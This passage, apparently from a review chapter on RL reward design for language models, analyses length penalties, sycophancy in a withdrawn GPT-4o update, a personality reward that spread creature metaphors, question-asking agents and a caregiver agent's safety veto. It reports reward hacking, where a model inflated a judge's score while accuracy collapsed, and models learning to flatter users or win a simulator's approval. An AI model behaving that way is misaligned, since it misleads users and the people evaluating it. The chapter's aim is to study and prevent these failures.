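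The fixed variant, CONCUR-T, applies both conditions throughout training. The adaptive variant, CONCUR-A, can drop the condition on responses at the maximum. It counts how often the preference reward agrees with the task reward about which of two passing responses is better, using only pairs with different task rewards. Once at least 61 groups have been measured, it drops the condition for as long as agreements outnumber disagreements by more than two standard errors. This assumes that a preference reward that usually agrees with the task can also be trusted to rank the perfect responses. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not test this assumption. On a right-or-wrong task such as maths, all passing responses have the same task reward, so there are no pairs to count and the two variants compute the same scores.

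### Results on four tasks

Leng and colleagues trained each model for 300 steps on an equal mixture of maths, programming, instruction-following and writing prompts, with eight responses per prompt. Each task had a gated length reward. For writing, the task reward was the share of rubric criteria that a judge model marked as met, and there was also a gated quality score from a reward model.

The comparison covers CONCUR, GDPO, and a version of GDPO that gave all the gated rewards a weight of 0. The scores below run from 0 to 100. The average covers 15 benchmarks, six of them in maths. A second judge, not used in training, also scored the writing.

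| Model and method | Maths | Code | Instructions | Writing | Writing, second judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, GDPO | 41.33 | 59.03 | 67.56 | 62.31 | 50.23 | 54.31 |
| GDPO, gated rewards dropped | 49.22 | 60.85 | 67.01 | 57.01 | 40.05 | 56.66 |
| CONCUR-T | 48.76 | 59.12 | 68.20 | 68.59 | 52.43 | 58.69 |
| CONCUR-A | 49.45 | 59.70 | 68.60 | 66.82 | 51.68 | 58.80 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GDPO | 46.64 | 61.61 | 70.67 | 66.19 | 54.51 | 58.35 |
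| GDPO, gated rewards dropped | 55.52 | 62.74 | 67.21 | 61.61 | 44.46 | 60.52 |
| CONCUR-T | 56.38 | 63.15 | 70.53 | 73.61 | 60.10 | 64.01 |
| CONCUR-A | 55.91 | 60.76 | 70.06 | 73.19 | 59.05 | 63.17 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, GDPO | 50.24 | 54.75 | 55.66 | 58.57 | 46.85 | 53.89 |
| GDPO, gated rewards dropped | 59.44 | 62.41 | 57.95 | 49.89 | 39.12 | 57.83 |
| CONCUR-T | 56.54 | 61.13 | 59.95 | 61.47 | 47.77 | 59.13 |
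| CONCUR-A | 58.30 | 60.21 | 58.89 | 61.05 | 47.25 | 59.35 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, dropping the gated rewards raised the maths score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. The pattern was the same on the other two models, so the length reward had been lowering the maths score even though it was gated. CONCUR kept most of the maths gain and improved writing. Both variants had a higher average than six other methods, including GRPO and SAW, on every model.

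The writing gains depend partly on which judge scores them. On Qwen3-4B-Base, CONCUR-T's lead over GDPO shrank from 6.3 points to 2.2 with the second judge. On the OLMo model it shrank from 2.9 to 0.9, and five of the seven methods that Leng and colleagues compared with CONCUR scored higher on writing. The OLMo model also still did better at maths and programming without the gated rewards, so a designer who cares only about those two tasks would have little reason to keep them.

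An extra test separated the effects of CONCUR's two conditions. Applying only the condition on task order raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points over GDPO on each model. Adding the condition on responses at the maximum raised maths scores by at least another 6.6 points. In writing, hardly any passing response reached the maximum, but by the end of GDPO training the length reward had become almost unrelated to the judge's criteria, with a correlation of about 0.04 within groups.

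Halving the weight of all the gated rewards was less effective. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored only 2 points higher than GDPO on maths and averaged 54.60. Even with a smaller weight, length is still the only reward that distinguishes between answers in groups where every answer is correct.

The benchmarks mostly measure the task, so they do not show how well the models kept to the preferred lengths. The gain in accuracy came with some loss of brevity. During training, the length scores of passing maths and writing responses fell under both variants, although they ended higher than when the gated rewards were dropped.

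All the evidence comes from one mixture of tasks, with four length rewards and one quality score as the gated rewards. The tables appear to report one training run per method and model, so the small differences between CONCUR-T and CONCUR-A mean little. Leng and colleagues recommend the fixed variant, partly because the adaptive one did worse on programming with Qwen3-8B-Base after relaxing the condition based on a barely positive agreement score. They also note that the strict task order is wrong for a designer who would accept a slightly lower task reward for a much better preference score.

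### Comparing length only among correct answers

Some methods do the opposite of CONCUR. They give wrong answers no length score and use length only to rank correct ones, so the model keeps learning to be brief after it has solved a problem.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Think Dense, Not Long* because wrong answers distort the comparison. Suppose two of eight answers are correct, both are 1,000 tokens long, and a correct answer earns 1 point minus 0.0005 per token, while a wrong one earns 0. Each correct answer then earns 0.5, which is 0.375 above the group's average of 0.125. Without the penalty, it would be 0.75 above the average. In effect, each correct answer's length is compared with 250 tokens, because the six wrong answers count as if they had no length.

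This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the example, the penalty also halves the standard deviation, so the final advantage is the same with or without the penalty. In GRPO, the distortion can therefore arise only when the correct answers differ in length.

Peng and colleagues' method, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), compares each correct answer's length with the average for correct answers and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the length advantage by the share of answers that are correct, so length matters less on hard problems. If the overall penalty strength were 1, the answer that is 10% too long in the earlier group of eight correct answers would lose about 0.5 points, and a wrong answer in the evenly split group would lose 0.57. The length penalty is still large for such a small difference in length,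 but it no longer exceeds the penalty for a wrong answer.

They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems and tested them on four sets of maths problems. The baseline without a length penalty is RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses and does not divide by the standard deviation. Each cell gives average accuracy and average response length in tokens.

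| Starting model | RLOO, no length penalty | GRPO with a plain length penalty | DDCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 68.1%, 6,061 | 64.6%, 4,747 | 68.5%, 4,908 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.5%, 4,182 | 68.3%, 2,981 | 72.2%, 3,095 |

DDCA shortened answers by 19% and 26% with almost no change in accuracy, while the plain penalty lowered it by about 4 points. The plain penalty did the most damage on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, where accuracy fell from 85.1% to 76.1% for one model and from 87.2% to 77.2% for the other, whose answers there averaged just 224 tokens. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, accuracy fell by 1.7 and 3.3 points. Peng and colleagues say that a fixed penalty hurts hard problems and is too weak on easy ones, but their results suggest otherwise.

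*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also bases its length reward on the number and lengths of the correct answers in the group. It gives −1 to a response that exceeds the maximum length, which is less than a wrong answer receives. *DRPO* (2025) separates the learning signals for correct and wrong answers, because GRPO can give a correct but long answer a negative advantage. Shorter correct answers count for more, but the signal for every correct answer stays positive.

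Tan and colleagues apply the idea to the quality of reasoning. A judge model scores each solution 0, 0.5 or 1, and their method, PAPO, standardises these scores among correct answers only. The gate matters because a model can raise the judge's score without solving the problems. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the judge's score alone, its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, first rose to 44.0%. The model then began to write longer answers, which the judge scored higher. Accuracy later fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's score approached its maximum.

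Multiplying the judge's score by correctness prevented the crash but barely beat training on correctness alone (46.7% versus 46.3%). PAPO reached 51.3% and scored higher in 28 of 30 comparisons across five models and six benchmarks.

Yet in Leng and colleagues' experiments, PAPO had the lowest maths score of the seven methods compared with CONCUR, on all three models. The likely reason is that it was used to reward shorter answers. Learning to reason better probably helps the model with other problems, but a shorter correct answer is not necessarily better reasoned, and PAPO's standardisation, like GDPO's, gives small length differences full strength. Ranking correct answers by a preference is therefore safest when the preference supports the task, or when its effect is bounded, as in DDCA.

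### How short an answer can be

The experiments so far differ in their data, models and training time, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular formula or simply the resulting length affects accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained models with several length-control methods in otherwise matched conditions and varied the strength of each. The reward formulas of two of the methods were:

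- RLOO-LP: a correct answer earns 1 − α × (a score between 0 and 1 that rises with its length relative to other correct answers), and a wrong answer earns 0.
- ALP: every answer loses β × length × the share of correct answers in its group, with a minimum share of one answer. Length therefore costs more on easy problems.

The third method, from *DRPO*, weights a correct answer of length L by exp((1 − L/C)/λ), where C is the maximum length. If C is 16,000 tokens and λ is 0.5, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens gets about 1.65 times the weight of one of 8,000.

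In many of the tests, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. Nohara and colleagues trained only one model with all three methods, and it showed this pattern with each. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base with ALP scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a length penalty scored 19.5% at more than 12,000. A length penalty can therefore improve accuracy if it is not too strong. But Qwen3-1.7B did as well or slightly better without one, and the best penalty strength differed between methods and models, so designers still have to search for it.

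Nohara and colleagues also explain why long answers can do worse. They sampled many answers to each problem and found that the most common answer was right more often as reasoning got longer, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. But individual answers also strayed more from the most common one. The best reasoning length can therefore be greater for someone who samples several answers and takes the most common one than for someone who samples only one.

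The length reward can also favor short responses on some questions and long ones on others, since some questions need more reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) first checks whether short or long reasoning is more accurate on a question. If short reasoning is more accurate, it subtracts the response's length, as a fraction of the maximum length, from the reward. If long reasoning is more accurate, it adds that fraction, and if there is no difference, it ignores length. The length term is at most 1 point, the reward for a correct answer, so a wrong answer cannot score higher than a correct one.

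Removing a length penalty can also put the task at risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) trains a model with a rubric reward for good reasoning steps and a reward for the final answer. Without the length penalty, responses grew until they became unstable, with no matching gain in correctness. With plain GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing, because the model could earn the reward for a right answer without showing any reasoning. With the full method, which includes both the rubric and the penalty, response length stayed stable throughout training.

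## User preferences in language-model products and agents

A program can't measure how much a user liked a response the way it can count the response's tokens. Companies that run chat products infer this from users' ratings, and researchers who train agents for longer tasks often use a second language model that plays the user. Either source can reward behaviour that people would not want on reflection.

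### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

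OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and so probably amplified the shift.

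A new reward can have this effect even if nobody changes the weight of the old one. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and the ratings give the flattering one 1.5 points more. Training on the sum then favours the flattering answer by half a point. OpenAI has not published its reward weights or the formula that combines the rewards, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happened.

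The complaints and the withdrawal are public, but the explanation comes only from OpenAI. Press reports such as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* repeat the company's account of the cause. OpenAI calls this account an early assessment and does not report testing it by retraining the model without the ratings signal.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem for different reasons. The model generally did well on standard test sets, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the model, and OpenAI launched it because of that result. But OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings among their measures, so a model that has learned to collect thumbs-up will tend to do well in them even if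 its answers have not improved.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates before launch. It did not say whether it kept the ratings signal in training.

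### A personality reward that spread

ChatGPT has also let users choose a personality, and OpenAI trained one of them, "Nerdy", with a reward for playful style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, as a side effect, the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses.

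OpenAI compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward scored the outputs with creature words higher. The reward applied only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but the use of creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. It adds that later training could reinforce the habit, because developers reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even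 though it never had a Nerdy setting.

This is again a company's account of its own product, though it has more supporting evidence than the GPT-4o account. The parallel rise fits the explanation, but retraining without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test. OpenAI reports no loss of task performance here either, only an odd choice of words. A condition in the reward code controls when the model receives the reward, but the learned behaviour may still appear when that condition isn't met. Designers who reward a style for some users should therefore also measure it in responses to other users.

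### Agents that ask questions

An agent that works on a task for many steps can stop to ask for help, and users differ in how they prefer to be asked. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train agents to ask useful questions in the way each user prefers. The two tasks are finding the functions in a software project that need changing and answering difficult research questions by searching documents.

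A language model first rewrites each detailed request as a vague one. The software requests shrink from 194 words to 11 on average. A simulated user, played by GPT-5-Nano, has the detailed version and can use it to answer questions. Each simulated user also has one of 20 interaction preferences, such as one question at a time, multiple-choice questions only, or no questions at all. Training uses 12 of these preferences, leaving 8 for testing.

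The composite reward is the sum of a task reward and two preference rewards:

| Component | What it measures | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether the agent completes the task | The task score |
| Proactivity | How much effort the questions cost the user | +0.05 if all are low-effort, −0.1 for each medium-effort question, −0.5 for each high-effort one |
| Personalisation | Whether the agent follows the user's preference | +0.05 for full compliance, with penalties mostly between 0.1 and 1 for violations |

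A question is low-effort if the detailed request contains the answer. It is medium-effort if the user has to think and then reply that they don't know, and high-effort if they would have to look something up or inspect the code.

Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model with GRPO and then repeated the training without one or both preference rewards. The table gives scores out of 100 on vague requests, averaged over all 20 preferences:

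| Training | Software: task | Software: proactivity | Software: personalisation | Research: task | Research: proactivity | Research: personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
| Task reward only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 | 25.45 | 39.60 | 48.21 |
| Task and personalisation | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 | 23.00 | 44.79 | 77.18 |
| Task and proactivity | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 | 26.60 | 47.42 | 55.48 |
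| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 | 26.63 | 47.69 | 76.85 |

Adding both preference rewards barely changed the task scores, which fell by 0.5 points on software and rose by 1.2 on research compared with training on the task alone. But when only the personalisation reward was added to the task reward, the scores fell by 3.4 and 2.5 points. Sun and colleagues found that agents with no incentive to ask good questions tend to ask many poor ones instead of asking about what is blocking them. Some of the preferences encourage this. For example, one type of user wants at least three questions. The table doesn't show how much scores varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

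Training on the task alone also made the agent worse at following preferences than it was before training. For example, one test preference requires every question to be in JSON, a structured data format. Compliance with it fell from about 100% to about 30% during training without the personalisation reward.

The personalisation score counts only sessions in which the agent asks at least one question. If a user wants no questions, that user's average therefore excludes every session in which the agent complies.

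### When a question is worth asking

Clarifying questions can help the task because they supply missing information. Agents that could not ask questions scored 64.50 on software tasks with detailed requests and 44.11 on those with vague ones. Letting an untrained model ask questions did not close the gap, because it asked them badly. After training on all three rewards, the agent asked a question in every vague software task and rarely in detailed ones.

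The penalties were needed to keep the questions useful. In preliminary tests without penalties or bonuses, the agent asked 4.65 questions per task, of which 2.39 (about half) were good. With both, it asked 1.10, of which 1.02 (93%) were good, so the penalties also removed some questions that Sun and colleagues would have counted as good.

The size of a penalty determines which questions are worth asking. Before comparing attempts, the training algorithm limits each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1. Suppose a complete success earns 1 point, a success after one high-effort question earns about 0.5, and a failure earns about 0 whether or not the agent asked. The agent should then ask such a question only if the answer would more than double its chance of success. A question that raises the chance from 40% to 70% would lower the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.35, even though a user with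 an important bug to fix might gladly answer it.

Some preferences carry a penalty as large as the whole task reward. If an agent asks one easy question of a user who wants none and then solves the task completely, it earns 1 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.05 points, about what it would earn for failing without asking anything. This is reasonable if the user means the rule strictly, but many people who say "don't ask me anything" would still prefer one question to a failed task.

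When a request is complete, asking questions adds little, so training can at best preserve performance. Sun and colleagues trained the software agent only to locate functions, then tested it on full repairs. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague requests. On detailed requests, it fell from 55.8% to about 53%, a small difference on 100 tasks.

Thirty-three people with programming experience also worked with the agents on software problems. They gave the trained model an overall rating of 3.75, up from 3.45 for the untrained model and close to GPT-5's 3.79. But the trained model resolved about as many problems as the untrained one (71% and 70%), while GPT-5 resolved 85%. People apparently liked the interaction better without getting more work done. Some also complained of generic or excessive questions, and the trained model asked them more high-effort questions than the other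 models did, though it had asked very few in simulation.

### Caregiver agents and the safety term

Some conduct is unacceptable however well the task goes. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a 9-billion-parameter model to act as a caregiver for a simulated dementia patient. The agent must help with a task such as taking medication while the patient is confused about a fact, for example whether they have already taken it. Song and colleagues intend it as a practice tool for students, not for use with patients.

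A judge model scores each conversation for progress on the care task (up to 8 points), the manner of care (up to 8) and the patient's final state (up to 4). The agent also earns points at each turn when the patient's distress or resistance, each rated from 0 to 3, falls. A separate check flags serious safety violations, such as agreeing that the patient may take a second dose or threatening a patient who is already upset.

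In the simplest version, a safety violation deducts 5 points from the sum of a conversation's scores. An unsafe conversation with scores of 8, 6 and 4 then totals 13, while a safe one with scores of 5, 4 and 3 totals 12. Training favours the unsafe conversation because its higher scores more than offset the deduction.

Standardising each reward separately, as GDPO does, doesn't solve this. The weight of the safety term then depends on how many conversations in the group are unsafe. With ten conversations per group and the formula that Song and colleagues print, the standardised safety scores are:

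| Unsafe conversations out of ten | Score for each unsafe one | Score for each safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −2.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | none are safe |

If only one conversation is unsafe and it is one standard deviation above average on each of the other four rewards, it gets 4 − 3 = 1, so training makes it more likely. If half the conversations are unsafe, training makes an unsafe one more likely when its other rewards total just over 1. As with the length scores in the previous section, a larger raw penalty would not change these numbers.

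T²-GRPO takes safety out of the sum of rewards. It discards an unsafe conversation's other scores and assigns it an advantage of −16 at every turn. It ranks each of the five other rewards within the group on a scale from −1 to 1, so a safe conversation's total can never fall below −5. Every unsafe conversation therefore ranks below every safe one, and training still discourages unsafe conversations when all ten in a group are unsafe.

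| Training | Care quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example dialogues only | 0.57 | 14.1% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the safety veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Ranking and rewards at each turn, no veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto accounts for most of the improvement in safety. Adding it to GDPO slightly lowered care quality, which Song and colleagues attribute to more conservative behaviour. It caused no measurable loss when the ranking and turn rewards were in place. But the veto acts only during training, and about 1 test conversation in 50 still contained a serious violation, so a product would also need hard limits on what the agent may do.

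Song and colleagues describe the turn rewards as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged. That guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end of the conversation, and here it is not. The rewards for distress add up to the patient's initial distress minus the final distress, so they reward a calm ending. This suits the purpose, but it can change the best policy.

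### How much the judge matters

A veto makes the safety judge's mistakes more harmful, because one wrong flag cancels the reward for everything else the agent did well. Song and colleagues compared the judge they used in training with a model from another company on 2,000 conversations by the trained agent. The two disagreed on 47, mostly about whether the caregiver was being firm or coercive. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87.

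Those two figures are consistent only if the judges flagged roughly 10% of the conversations. The third model, which produced the results table, flagged violations in only 2.1%. The comparison between training methods may still be valid, since the same judge scored them all, but the absolute rates seem to depend heavily on which model is the judge.

As an outside check on the judge's care-quality scores, ten caregivers and experts compared 400 pairs of responses. The scores matched the majority judgment 81.3% of the time. The judge picked the opposite winner in only 6% of pairs, and most other mismatches were near-ties. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and least when comparing T²-GRPO with GPT-5.4, a strong general model. Some valued natural conversation more, while others cared more about calming the patient.

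### Simulated users

The agents that ask questions and the caregiver agents both learn from conversations with a simulated person, who also affects the reward. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the simulator matters by training copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same judges and changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

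In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. The first assistant had earned higher rewards during training, but only by adapting to a simulator that behaved unlike a person. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, while a larger fine-tuned simulator helped.

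The choice of simulator made the most difference in open-ended work such as creative writing. In maths and programming, Suh and colleagues found no significant difference on their benchmark, probably because those tasks have correct answers that don't depend on how the user behaves. A poor simulator is therefore most harmful where success depends mostly on preferences.

Simulated users tend to err in the agent's favour. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators volunteered more information at the start, pushed back less when something went wrong and often gave higher ratings. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators may also agree with an agent's errors, so that the agent learns to win approval instead of completing the task. The GPT-4o case was similar,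 except that the approval came from people clicking thumbs-up rather than from a model.

Testing an agent with several simulators gives some protection. Sun and colleagues ran their trained software agent with five models as the user. Its task score stayed between 54.66 and 58.06, but its proactivity score ranged from 74.85 to 89.45. The task result is fairly robust, but the measured quality of the agent's questions depends on which model answers them.

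*MIMESIS* (2026) presents a user simulator trained on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with nine user models that neither group had seen in training, and this held for all nine. Those models were also simulators, so the result is weaker evidence than a study with people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three existing test suites failed to detect a simulated user that favoured one agent, although the bias changed the agents' scores and ranks.

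### Preferences that differ or change

Pooling users' ratings can train a model to ignore a minority's preferences, even if every rating is accurate. Suppose 70% of users like a warm compliment at the start of each answer and 30% dislike it. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, compliments earn 0.4 points on average, so the model learns to give them to everyone. Increasing the weight on the ratings makes this worse for the minority. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawn update, acknowledges that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

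Simulated users can hide differences between groups of real users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes research in which simulators imitated some demographic and dialect groups less accurately than others. An agent trained with such simulators could suit the average user and still serve some groups badly.

Rewarding the agent for following each user's stated preference avoids the pooling. It also seems to generalise, since Sun and colleagues found that compliance improved on the eight preferences they kept out of training. But most of these concern the form of a question, such as its language or length, which is easy to state and check. A preference for candour over reassurance is harder to score. Judging by the goblins, a style rewarded for one group may also spread to others.

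People also change their minds. In its first statement, as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's user forum, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one answer, but they may judge the same advice differently a week later.

The caregiver agents can respond to changes within a conversation because their reward depends on the patient's state at each turn. The simulated users in the software and research tasks keep one preference throughout. Suppose a user first asks for no questions and later says that questions are fine. A reward with the first instruction built in would still deduct a full point for the next question. The reward therefore needs the user's latest instruction as an input, just as the delivery robot's reward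 needed a record of which supply the robot had delivered last.
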